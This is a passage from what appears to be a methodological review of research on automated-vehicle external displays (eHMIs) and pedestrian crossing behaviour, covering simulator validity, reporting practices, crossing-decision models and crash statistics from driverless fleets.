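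A score that includes both CIT and the safety margin can also count the same earlier start twice.

Some methods avoid choosing weights. In *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for good eHMIs. Thirty-seven people each crossed a virtual street 20 times and rated the eHMI after every crossing. The first five designs were the same for everyone. The program then used each person's earlier results to choose the next design, varying nine properties, including colour, blinking rate, size and the volume of a spoken "Stopping".

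The program looked for designs on the Pareto front, meaning that no other design it had tried was at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The goals were better ratings for trust, predictability, mental demand, perceived safety, acceptance and appearance, plus a shorter time to start crossing. The designs it selected tended to be large and loud and to flash about 3 times per second, and their colors were often close to cyan.

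The program's only behavioral goal was to get pedestrians to start crossing sooner, in a simulation where an AV always stopped. Colley and colleagues logged collisions, but the program didn't use them. It would therefore favor an eHMI equally whether people started sooner because they were better informed or because they had stopped checking. Perceived safety ratings couldn't correct this problem, because they did not correlate with start times across all the crossings.

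Participants felt safer and started crossing sooner over the 20 crossings, but they were also getting used to an AV that always stopped. Colley and colleagues accept that repeated exposure probably contributed to the rise in perceived safety. A control group that saw 20 randomly chosen designs would show how much of the improvement came from the optimisation.

The start times are puzzling because they averaged 10.2 s for women and 11.4 s for men for designs on the Pareto front, while the AV stopped after about 25 s. Either the clock started partway through the trial, perhaps when the participant reached the kerb, or many people crossed before the AV had stopped, and the paper's definition doesn't make clear which.

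Setting limits before optimising is safer. The researcher first rejects every design that increases crossings in front of non-yielding cars or close crossings by more than an agreed amount, then picks the quickest or most comfortable of the rest. Collisions are too rare to guide this search over 20 trials, and even crossings in front of non-yielding cars give a noisy result for one person. The chosen design therefore needs a separate test that uses new participants and includes a false signal.

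### Standards and customary measures

In *eHMI for All*, Colley and colleagues list duration, trust, perceived safety and mental demand as de facto standard measures for eHMIs. The last three are ratings, and duration combines waiting time and walking time. A study could therefore report all four without recording whether any participant stepped in front of a moving car.

In 2018, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TR 23049, a technical report on AVs' external visual signals. According to Colley and colleagues, it recommends that an AV communicate its intention instead of giving instructions such as "Go". The two-lane results support that advice, since "Walk" on a far-lane AV misled more people than "Braking". But the advice is about what a signal should convey, so researchers who follow it still have to choose measures that would reveal a dangerous signal.

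### A reporting checklist

A paper that compares two conditions should report the choices fixed in the written plan, such as the signal timing, the time measures and the instructions, together with the following:

- The numbers of participants, trials, crossings, close crossings and collisions in each condition, separately for yielding, non-yielding and false-signal trials.
- The endpoint of the safety margin, the rule for cars that stop short of the path, and the full range of values as well as the average.
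- The share of people who started before the signal came on.
- The number of correct signals each person saw before a false one, with the first false signal reported separately.
- The rule for excluding people or trials, the number excluded in each condition, and the results with everyone included.
- The main comparison chosen in advance, the largest increase in risk that would be acceptable, and a confidence interval that allows for repeated trials by the same person.
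- Ratings for pedestrians alone if participants also took other roles.
- The parts and weights of any combined score, and whether other reasonable weights change the ranking.
- The position logs, signal timings and analysis code, so that others can recalculate the measures with different definitions.

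## Relating simulator results to real roads

An eHMI that prompts people to start crossing half a second sooner in a headset may have a larger effect, a smaller one or none on a real street. Researchers can test this directly by having people make the same crossing in both settings, but few have done so, and their results are mixed.

### Absolute and relative validity

A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same values as the street. It has relative validity if it at least gives the same direction and order of effects. Suppose that a street and three simulators give these average crossing initiation times (CITs) in front of a yielding car:

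| | Without eHMI | With eHMI | Effect of the eHMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 3.0 s | 2.7 s | 0.3 s sooner |
| Simulator A | 3.5 s | 3.2 s | 0.3 s sooner |
| Simulator B | 3.6 s | 2.7 s | 0.9 s sooner |
| Simulator C | 3.0 s | 3.1 s | 0.1 s later |

Times in Simulator A are half a second too long in every condition, but the difference between conditions is correct. Simulator B correctly shows a benefit, but at three times its real size. Simulator C's values are closest to the street's on average, yet its results would lead a researcher to reject a useful eHMI. Relative validity is enough for choosing between two designs, but predicting how many seconds or collisions a design will save requires absolute validity.

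Absolute validity requires an equivalence test, in which the whole confidence interval for the difference between street and simulator must lie within preset limits, such as ±0.2 s. A non-significant difference isn't enough to establish it, just as it isn't enough to show that two designs are equivalent.

To assess relative validity, the researcher tests whether the effect of the eHMI differs between the simulator and the real road. Testing the effect for significance in each setting separately isn't enough, since nearly identical effects can give p = 0.04 in one and p = 0.06 in the other.

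### Walking speeds and gaps in Virginia

*Demonstration of virtual reality simulation as a tool* (2023) compares pedestrians at a real crossing between junctions with people in a virtual copy of it. *Wait or cross?* credits the study to Angulo and colleagues and reports 153 pedestrians on video and 49 participants in virtual reality.

The average walking speed was 3.32 mph (1.48 m/s) on the street and 3.52 mph (1.57 m/s) in virtual reality, so a 3.5 m lane takes 0.13 s less to cross in the simulator. The difference in speed wasn't significant (p = 0.14). If the p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the 90% confidence interval used for equivalence tests runs from about 0.01 m/s slower in virtual reality to 0.19 m/s faster. The speeds are therefore similar, but these results don't rule out a 13% difference.

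The results for gaps are harder to interpret. The median accepted gap was 8.05 s on the street and 8.20 s in virtual reality, again with no significant difference. Yet *Wait or cross?* describes the same study's participants as more conservative in virtual reality. It gives the critical gap, the size that people are as likely to accept as to refuse, as 5.12 s on the street and 7 s in virtual reality.

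Both can be true, because the median accepted gap depends heavily on which gaps are available. Suppose people see gaps of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 s. Those who accept anything over 5 s take four of them, with a median of 9 s. Those who accept anything over 7 s take three, with a median of 10 s. Their thresholds differ by 2 s but their medians by only 1 s, and adding more long gaps would shrink the difference. The critical gap is more useful for designing a simulator study, because the researcher chooses the gaps. Most simulator participants might refuse a 6 s gap that most people on this street would take.

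In *Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety*, Bhagavathula, Williams and colleagues (2020) compared people's judgements, rather than their walking, in equivalent real and virtual settings. Participants at Virginia Tech reported whether they intended to cross, estimated a vehicle's speed and distance, and rated the safety and risk of crossing. Only the speed estimates and the sense of presence (the feeling of really being there) differed significantly between the settings. The researchers conclude that virtual reality is suitable for vehicle speeds up to 25 mph. Many of the eHMI experiments described above used faster cars, including the three-day study by Colley and colleagues, where traffic moved at 50 km/h (31 mph).

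### A real AV and its virtual copy

*Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, University of Alcalá, Spain, 2024) compares crossings in front of a real AV with crossings in a digital copy of the same street. The 18 participants were aged 24 to 62. The virtual part used the set-up from *Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions*, with gentle or harder braking and with or without the green light bar.

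*Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) describes the field test, in which a backup driver and a supervisor sat in the car on the street. To keep the crossing feeling risky, the researchers didn't tell participants that the car would stop every time.

Martín Serrano and colleagues measured crossing initiation time from when the participant saw the AV to when they decided to cross. For each difference between street and simulator, they report a "certainty", which is 100% minus the p-value of a one-sided test, but not the size of the difference in seconds or metres. A certainty above 95% meets the usual threshold for significance, but it isn't the probability that the difference is real.

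| In virtual reality, participants… | Gentle braking, no light | Harder braking, no light | Gentle braking, light | Harder braking, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took longer to decide to cross (CIT) | 95.9% | 88.4% | 67.5% | 33.9% |
| Let the AV come closer before deciding to cross | 99.8% | 99.3% | 88.0% | 77.6% |
| Looked at the AV for longer while crossing | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

Without the light, people hesitated more in the simulator than on the street, but the difference was much smaller with it. The simulator may therefore exaggerate the benefit of an eHMI, as simulator B does in the invented example. The light led people in virtual reality to cross while the AV was farther away under both braking styles, but on the street this effect was significant only when the AV braked gently.

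One possible reason is that the virtual light was easier to see. Participants said it contributed more to their confidence than the real one did, at least when the car braked gently, and the researchers suggest adjusting its brightness to match. The study had 18 participants and did not directly test whether the light's effect differed between settings, so the exaggeration is suspected but not established. On another measure, the number of strides taken in the four seconds around the decision to cross, the light had a smaller effect in virtual reality. When the AV braked gently, the light raised the average from 2.54 to 3.29 strides on the street but only from 2.22 to 2.53 in virtual reality.

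Martín Serrano and colleagues also combined four measures into one test and reported 99.9% certainty that people were more cautious in the simulator when the AV braked gently without a light. The formula assumes that the measures are independent, but someone who takes longer to decide also lets the car come closer, so the test counts some of the same evidence twice.

### Test track, CAVE and headset

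*Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments* (Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues, 2021) compared a test track with the two main types of simulator, a CAVE and a headset. The track was a car park near Munich with a lane 4.8 m wide. The simulators were in Versailles and showed a virtual copy of the car park. Each setting had 30 participants aged 20 to 35. Two cars passed at 30 or 50 km/h with a gap of 1 to 5 s between them, and participants stepped forward when they would have started to cross.

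| | Test track | CAVE | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps accepted | 47.5% | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| CIT in 3 s gaps compared with the track | (baseline) | 0.44 to 0.51 s later | 0.39 to 0.40 s later |
| Accepted gaps in which the car would have hit the participant | 3.8% | 11.5% | 2.8% |

For the last row, the researchers used each person's usual walking speed to calculate whether they would have cleared the middle of the lane in time. People in the CAVE accepted almost as many gaps as those on the track but started later, so three times as many of their crossings would have ended in a collision. People in the headset also started late, but they rejected more gaps, which kept their collision rate low. On the track, most participants who accepted a gap started before the first car had completely passed, as in the French ageing studies.

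The sensors also differed, with light barriers on the track detecting a leg and the CAVE tracking only the head. Schneider and colleagues estimated from the headset group that this would make a difference of 0.1 s and corrected for it, so the remaining delay isn't simply due to which part of the body moves first.

There is only weak evidence that car speed affected gap acceptance differently on the track and in the simulators. The paper emphasises that the effect was significant only in the simulators, where people accepted shorter gaps when cars were faster. But on the model's log-odds scale, the effect was 2.0 on the track, 3.0 in the CAVE and 3.1 in the headset. The confidence interval for the track runs from −0.4 to 4.6, so the effect there could have been absent or larger than in either simulator.

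Other comparisons have produced conflicting results on whether virtual reality makes people more or less cautious. Postuma, de Haan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia*, cite evidence that people with normal sight choose more unsafe gaps in virtual reality, especially in front of fast cars. The conflict may come partly from how participants indicate their decisions. Schneider and colleagues discuss an experiment by Feldstein and Dyszak in which participants stepped back once it was no longer safe to cross. Those wearing a headset stepped back when the car was about 2 s away, compared with 2.8 s in the real setting. If virtual reality makes people slower to respond, they will seem less cautious in experiments like this one, but more cautious in those where they step forward to cross.

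Comparisons between headsets and CAVEs are no more consistent. According to Schneider and colleagues, one team found that people accepted smaller gaps in a headset, while people in a CAVE distinguished more clearly between gap sizes. Another found that 11- and 12-year-olds crossed more slowly and had more collisions in a headset. The headset and CAVE results at Minho also conflicted, but too much else had changed to tell whether the equipment was the cause.

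### The same safety device in both settings

Of these comparisons, only the one involving the light at Alcalá tested whether a safety measure that works in a simulator also works on a street. In *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians' road crossing*, Wiczorek and Protzak (2022) did the same for a walking frame that detects the kerb and vibrates cuffs on the user's arms as a reminder to stop and look. They tested it with 23 people in a headset and 26 on a quiet street, all aged 65 or over.

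In virtual reality, participants turned their heads more often with the device on (7.9 times against 6.5). They also did so on the street, though the difference there was only marginally significant. People stopped at the virtual kerb slightly more often with the device (2.2 times against 1.6 in 18 trials, p = 0.07), but on the street it made no difference to how long they took to approach the road. This mismatch could come from comparing two different measures, stopping and approach time, as much as from the change in setting.

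About 70% of the headset group agreed that the device increased traffic safety, but most people in the street test reported no advantage from it.

### Headset and browser

The three-day experiment by Colley and colleagues also had a browser version, which used cheaper equipment than the headset version. The German participants who used a mouse and keyboard waited 6.55 s on the pavement, compared with 10.83 s in the headset. Their average feeling of safety was 1.03 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 2.15 in the headset. This 1.12-point gap is more than four times the 0.24-point difference that the eHMI made in the headset.

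Participants averaged 0.18 collisions per crossing in the browser and 0.11 in the headset. Colley and colleagues classed the two as comparable because the data fit "no difference" about three times better than "a difference". But 13 people crossing six times each produced only about 14 collisions, so the evidence that the rates are equal is weak.

The eHMI lengthened the wait on the pavement in the headset but shortened it from 9.07 to 6.01 s in the browser, where the average also includes American participants. The two groups differed in age and recruitment as well as equipment. Still, a researcher with only one set of results would have reached a conclusion about whether the eHMI gets people moving sooner that the other set contradicts.

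### Why people behave differently

**Misjudged speed and distance.** People have often underestimated distances in headsets, although Schneider and colleagues cite evidence that newer ones reduce the problem. Limited resolution also makes distant cars hard to judge. If people can judge a car accurately only within 100 m, they have 12 s to watch it at 30 km/h but 7.2 s at 50 km/h. A car 42 m away at 50 km/h arrives in 3 s, but someone who thinks it is travelling at 40 km/h will expect it in 3.75 s. The direction of the speed error isn't settled. Underestimating speed would explain why people accept shorter gaps in front of faster cars, but Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier paper by the Virginia Tech researchers in which vehicles seemed faster in virtual reality than on a test track.

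Simulator participants face no bodily danger. Taken alone, this should make them bolder, yet the participants at Alcalá and in the Munich headset group were more cautious. Most of the simulator participants in the Munich study still rated a possible collision as at least "dangerous". But the real settings in these studies were also safe, since the Alcalá car always stopped and nobody at Munich walked in front of a car. The most important behavior to measure is how people act when a car isn't going to stop. Testing this on a real road is too dangerous, which is why simulators are needed, but it also means that researchers can't directly check whether the simulated behavior is valid.

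Half of the Alcalá participants had never worn a headset, and another third had worn one only once. The researchers suspect that curiosity made them walk more slowly and watch the AV for longer. They recommend practice crossings with virtual traffic, because exploring an empty street doesn't prepare people for cars. The novelty fades over many trials, but crossing the same road fifty times in an hour is also unlike how people normally cross roads.

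The Munich study tested only healthy adults under 36. The Alcalá participants covered a wider range of ages but were unusually familiar with AVs, as 39% said their knowledge was extensive and 44% had already interacted with one. Neither sample shows whether a simulator is valid for children or for people over 70, who may find the equipment harder to use and whose crossings carry more risk.

### Which measures suffer most

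Walking speed seems to carry over best from simulators to real roads, at least when participants physically walk. The Virginia study found a difference of 0.09 m/s, and the Alcalá participants walked slightly slower in virtual reality. Looking behavior carries over poorly in absolute terms, since the Alcalá participants watched the AV longer in virtual reality in every condition.

The Munich simulators delayed crossing initiation by about 0.4 to 0.5 s in 3 s gaps. That is close to the eHMI's full benefit in the Minho study (0.50 s) and in the Leeds study of crossing at night (0.58 s among late starters). A constant delay would cancel out when researchers compare two eHMIs in the same simulator, but the Alcalá results give reason to doubt that the delay is constant.

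Safety margins and collisions are affected most, because starting 0.4 s later shortens the margin by 0.4 s. A pedestrian who would have cleared the car's path with less than 0.4 s to spare is then hit. A modest timing error can therefore multiply the number of collisions, as the CAVE results show, although a simultaneous change in gap acceptance can mask the increase, as it did with the headset.

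### From a virtual collision to an injury

Even a simulator that reproduced crossing behavior perfectly wouldn't give a rate of injuries. That depends on four quantities:

injuries per year = encounters per year × share in which the pedestrian steps into danger × share of those in which nobody avoids contact × share of contacts that cause injury

An experiment with simulated cars mainly measures the second quantity. The researcher sets the first by choosing the number of trials, the programmer largely sets the third by deciding how the cars brake, and the software usually doesn't model the fourth. An eHMI that halves the second quantity halves injuries only if the others stay the same. If it also leads people to cross in front of AVs 30% more often, for instance instead of using a signal-controlled crossing farther along, injuries fall by 35% rather than 50%.

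Simulator software usually counts every contact equally, although faster impacts are more dangerous. A car travelling at 50 km/h that starts to brake at 8 m/s² when it is 10 m from a pedestrian hits them at 21 km/h. If it starts braking 7 m away, it hits them at 32 km/h, with about two and a half times as much energy. An eHMI that prevents many slow contacts but causes a few fast ones would lower the collision count but could still make the road more dangerous. Researchers can log the speed at contact with no extra effort and report fast impacts separately.

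Age matters because older people are more fragile. Wiczorek and Protzak cite German statistics in which people aged 60 and over made up about 20% of crash victims in 2019 and were three times as likely to die as younger victims. These figures imply that this age group accounted for about 43% of the deaths. An experiment with participants in their twenties provides no direct evidence about older pedestrians.

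Collision rates in the laboratory are also far higher than on real roads. The headset experiment by Colley and colleagues had about one collision for every nine crossings, and the French experiment had about one for every 940 trials. On real roads, Waymo reports that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers, or one every 263,000 miles.

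If every one of those crashes injured a pedestrian, which greatly overstates the danger, and a driver met one crossing pedestrian per mile, the human rate would be one injury in 263,000 encounters. The French laboratory rate is 280 times higher, and the rate in the headset experiment is 30,000 times higher. The human figure omits contacts that cause no injury, but including them is unlikely to close a gap that wide. Multiplying a laboratory collision rate by the number of crossings in a city would therefore give an absurdly high number of collisions. At most, the ratio between the collision rates in two laboratory conditions might hold on real roads.

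### Models of the decision to cross

No experiment can test every combination of speed, gap and traffic found on real roads. A computational model based on the results can predict how pedestrians will behave in the untested combinations.

Tian and colleagues built such a model from experiments in the Leeds CAVE. It assumes that people respond to how quickly the image of an approaching car grows in their eyes. For a car of width *w* at distance *Z* and speed *v*, the growth rate in radians per second is:

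growth rate = *wv* / (*Z*² + *w*²/4)

The image of a distant car grows slowly even if the car is fast, and the growth speeds up sharply as the car gets close. The model converts this rate into the probability *p* of accepting the gap:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −2.14 × log(growth rate) − 9.95

Here log is the natural logarithm, and the two numbers come from fitting the model to the data. For cars 1.95 m wide, the formula gives these acceptance rates:

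| Time gap | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 18% | 25% | 31% |
| 4 s | 43% | 53% | 61% |
| 5 s | 66% | 74% | 80% |

A second part of the model predicts CIT as a skewed distribution, with many prompt starts and a tail of late ones. People who cross start sooner when the car's image is growing quickly. To test the model, Tian and colleagues fitted it to ten of the twelve combinations of speed and gap, then used it to predict the other two. The predicted start times didn't differ significantly from the observed ones. Over the whole data set, the model's predictions of gap acceptance were typically off by about 5 percentage points.

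Traffic simulation then applies the rule to a particular road. If 50% of the gaps on a street are 3 s long, 30% are 4 s and 20% are 5 s, and traffic moves at 30 mph, people will accept about 43% of them. If instead 10% are 3 s, 20% are 4 s and 70% are 5 s, they will accept about 65%. Tian and colleagues provide a tool that does this for a stream of cars in a single lane and adds a simple model of walking.

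In continuous traffic, whether people accept a gap also depends on the gaps they have already refused. In one sequence with three consecutive gaps of 3 s, acceptance fell from 27.9% to 10.5% and then 8.1%. Tian and colleagues explain this by proposing that people are reluctant to accept a gap that looks no better than one they have refused. Part of the drop may simply be because the boldest people crossed in the first gap, leaving the more cautious ones waiting. The model has no term for such differences between people.

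A model built on simulator data also reproduces the simulator's errors. In the table, people are more likely to accept a 4 s gap when the car is faster. If simulators exaggerate that effect, as the Munich study suggests they might, the model will overestimate how many people step out in front of fast cars on a real road. An error of 5 percentage points is small for predicting waiting times but far larger than any realistic collision rate.

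In *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration of computational psychological theory*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) started from five behaviors that other researchers had observed in real traffic, such as drivers braking harder than necessary to encourage someone to cross, and pedestrians setting off before a yielding car has stopped. They then looked for the simplest combination of psychological theories that would produce all five, rather than fitting a curve to one data set.

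In the resulting model, a simulated pedestrian repeatedly does the following:

1. Estimate the car's position and speed from imprecise visual information.
2. Judge what the driver is likely to do, from the car's movement and from what would be in the driver's interest.
3. Weigh the future benefits and costs of each possible action, such as continuing, slowing down or stopping.
4. Act once the accumulated evidence favours one action strongly enough.

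Uncertainty about when a car will arrive explains why people hesitate even when a gap is long enough. Someone unsure whether a car is 3 or 5 s away loses a little time by wrongly assuming 3 s but could die by wrongly assuming 5 s. Uncertainty therefore makes crossing less worthwhile, even if the person is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the time.

Markkula and colleagues compared the model with 7,200 trials by 60 people in the Leeds CAVE. Only versions that both refined visual estimates over time and accumulated evidence gradually reproduced the two clusters of early and late starts in front of yielding cars. They then had a simulated driver and a simulated pedestrian interact, and compared the outcomes with 1,280 encounters in the linked simulators. The model predicted well how the time gap and the zebra markings affected who went first, even without being fitted to those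 encounters.

That is stronger evidence than a good fit, but both tests used simulator data, so they can't reveal errors that the simulators themselves introduce. In some versions of the model, the simulated people got stuck and never moved, and Markkula and colleagues excluded the versions where this tended to happen. They caution that their scenarios cover very little of what happens in real traffic and that realistic models for testing AVs will not be easy to achieve.

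Wang and colleagues propose comparing such models on ten observed behaviors in three stages: starting to cross, adapting on the way, and choosing an overall strategy. One of these behaviors is the "rolling" crossing, in which people facing dense traffic stop looking for one large gap and cross lane by lane. The model by Tian and colleagues covers only the first stage in detail. Neither this model nor the one by Markkula and colleagues includes an eHMI, so using them to compare eHMI designs would require adding a term for the eHMI's signal, estimated from experiments in which the signal is sometimes absent and sometimes wrong.

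### Crash records of AVs in service

Crash records document crashes and injuries on real roads. Waymo's latest analysis covers 270 million miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and counts crashes regardless of fault. Its figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with the 1,026 expected of human drivers over the same distance. The company also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

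Waymo's reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians has been stable as its mileage has grown. Waymo reported a 92% reduction over 56.7 million miles in an earlier paper, and the 93% reduction that Quartz reports covers 220 million miles through March 2026.

These comparisons use an estimate for human drivers, so they depend on how well that estimate matches the AVs' driving. Waymo uses crash rates for surface streets, which excludes freeways, and its cars drive only on urban roads it has mapped in advance. An average over several cities can also hide differences between them. The earlier figure of 68% fewer crashes comes from a four-city study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, but in Austin the AVs' crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*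 (2026).

The records support the claim that these AVs injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers would in the same areas, but they don't show why. The cars may notice people sooner, drive more slowly or brake harder, or pedestrians may behave differently around them. The records also don't count encounters in which nothing happened, so they can't be used to calculate a collision rate per crossing to compare with a simulator's.

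Measuring the effect of an eHMI from crashes alone would take a very long time. If a quarter of the 185 injury crashes involved a pedestrian, there were about 46 pedestrian crashes in 270 million miles. Detecting a halving of the collision rate takes about 47 collisions without the eHMI, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 275 million miles without the eHMI and the same distance with it.

### Which evidence answers which question

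| Question | Suitable evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does this eHMI help people tell yielding cars from non-yielding ones? | A simulator with both kinds of trial and a false signal | The effect may be larger or smaller on a street |
| Does the effect also occur outside the simulator? | The same task on a test track or closed road | Only encounters that are safe to stage |
| What would happen at other speeds or in denser traffic? | A model of crossing decisions in a traffic simulation | Errors carried over from the original data, and little information about rare mistakes |
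| Do these AVs injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers? | Crash records per mile, compared with human drivers in the same areas | No way to isolate the eHMI |

A trial on public roads could test how well simulator results match real ones. An operator could fit the same eHMI to all its cars, switch it on in a randomly chosen half, and use the cars' sensors to record when pedestrians start to cross and how much time they have to spare. Ordinary encounters would provide thousands of these timings long before there were enough crashes to compare. Running the same eHMI in a simulator, with the speeds and gaps recorded on the road, would then show how far the simulator results differed from the real ones. Because the trial would expose the public to a signal that might mislead them, it should follow simulator tests with false signals, and the operator should decide beforehand what rise in close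 crossings would end it.
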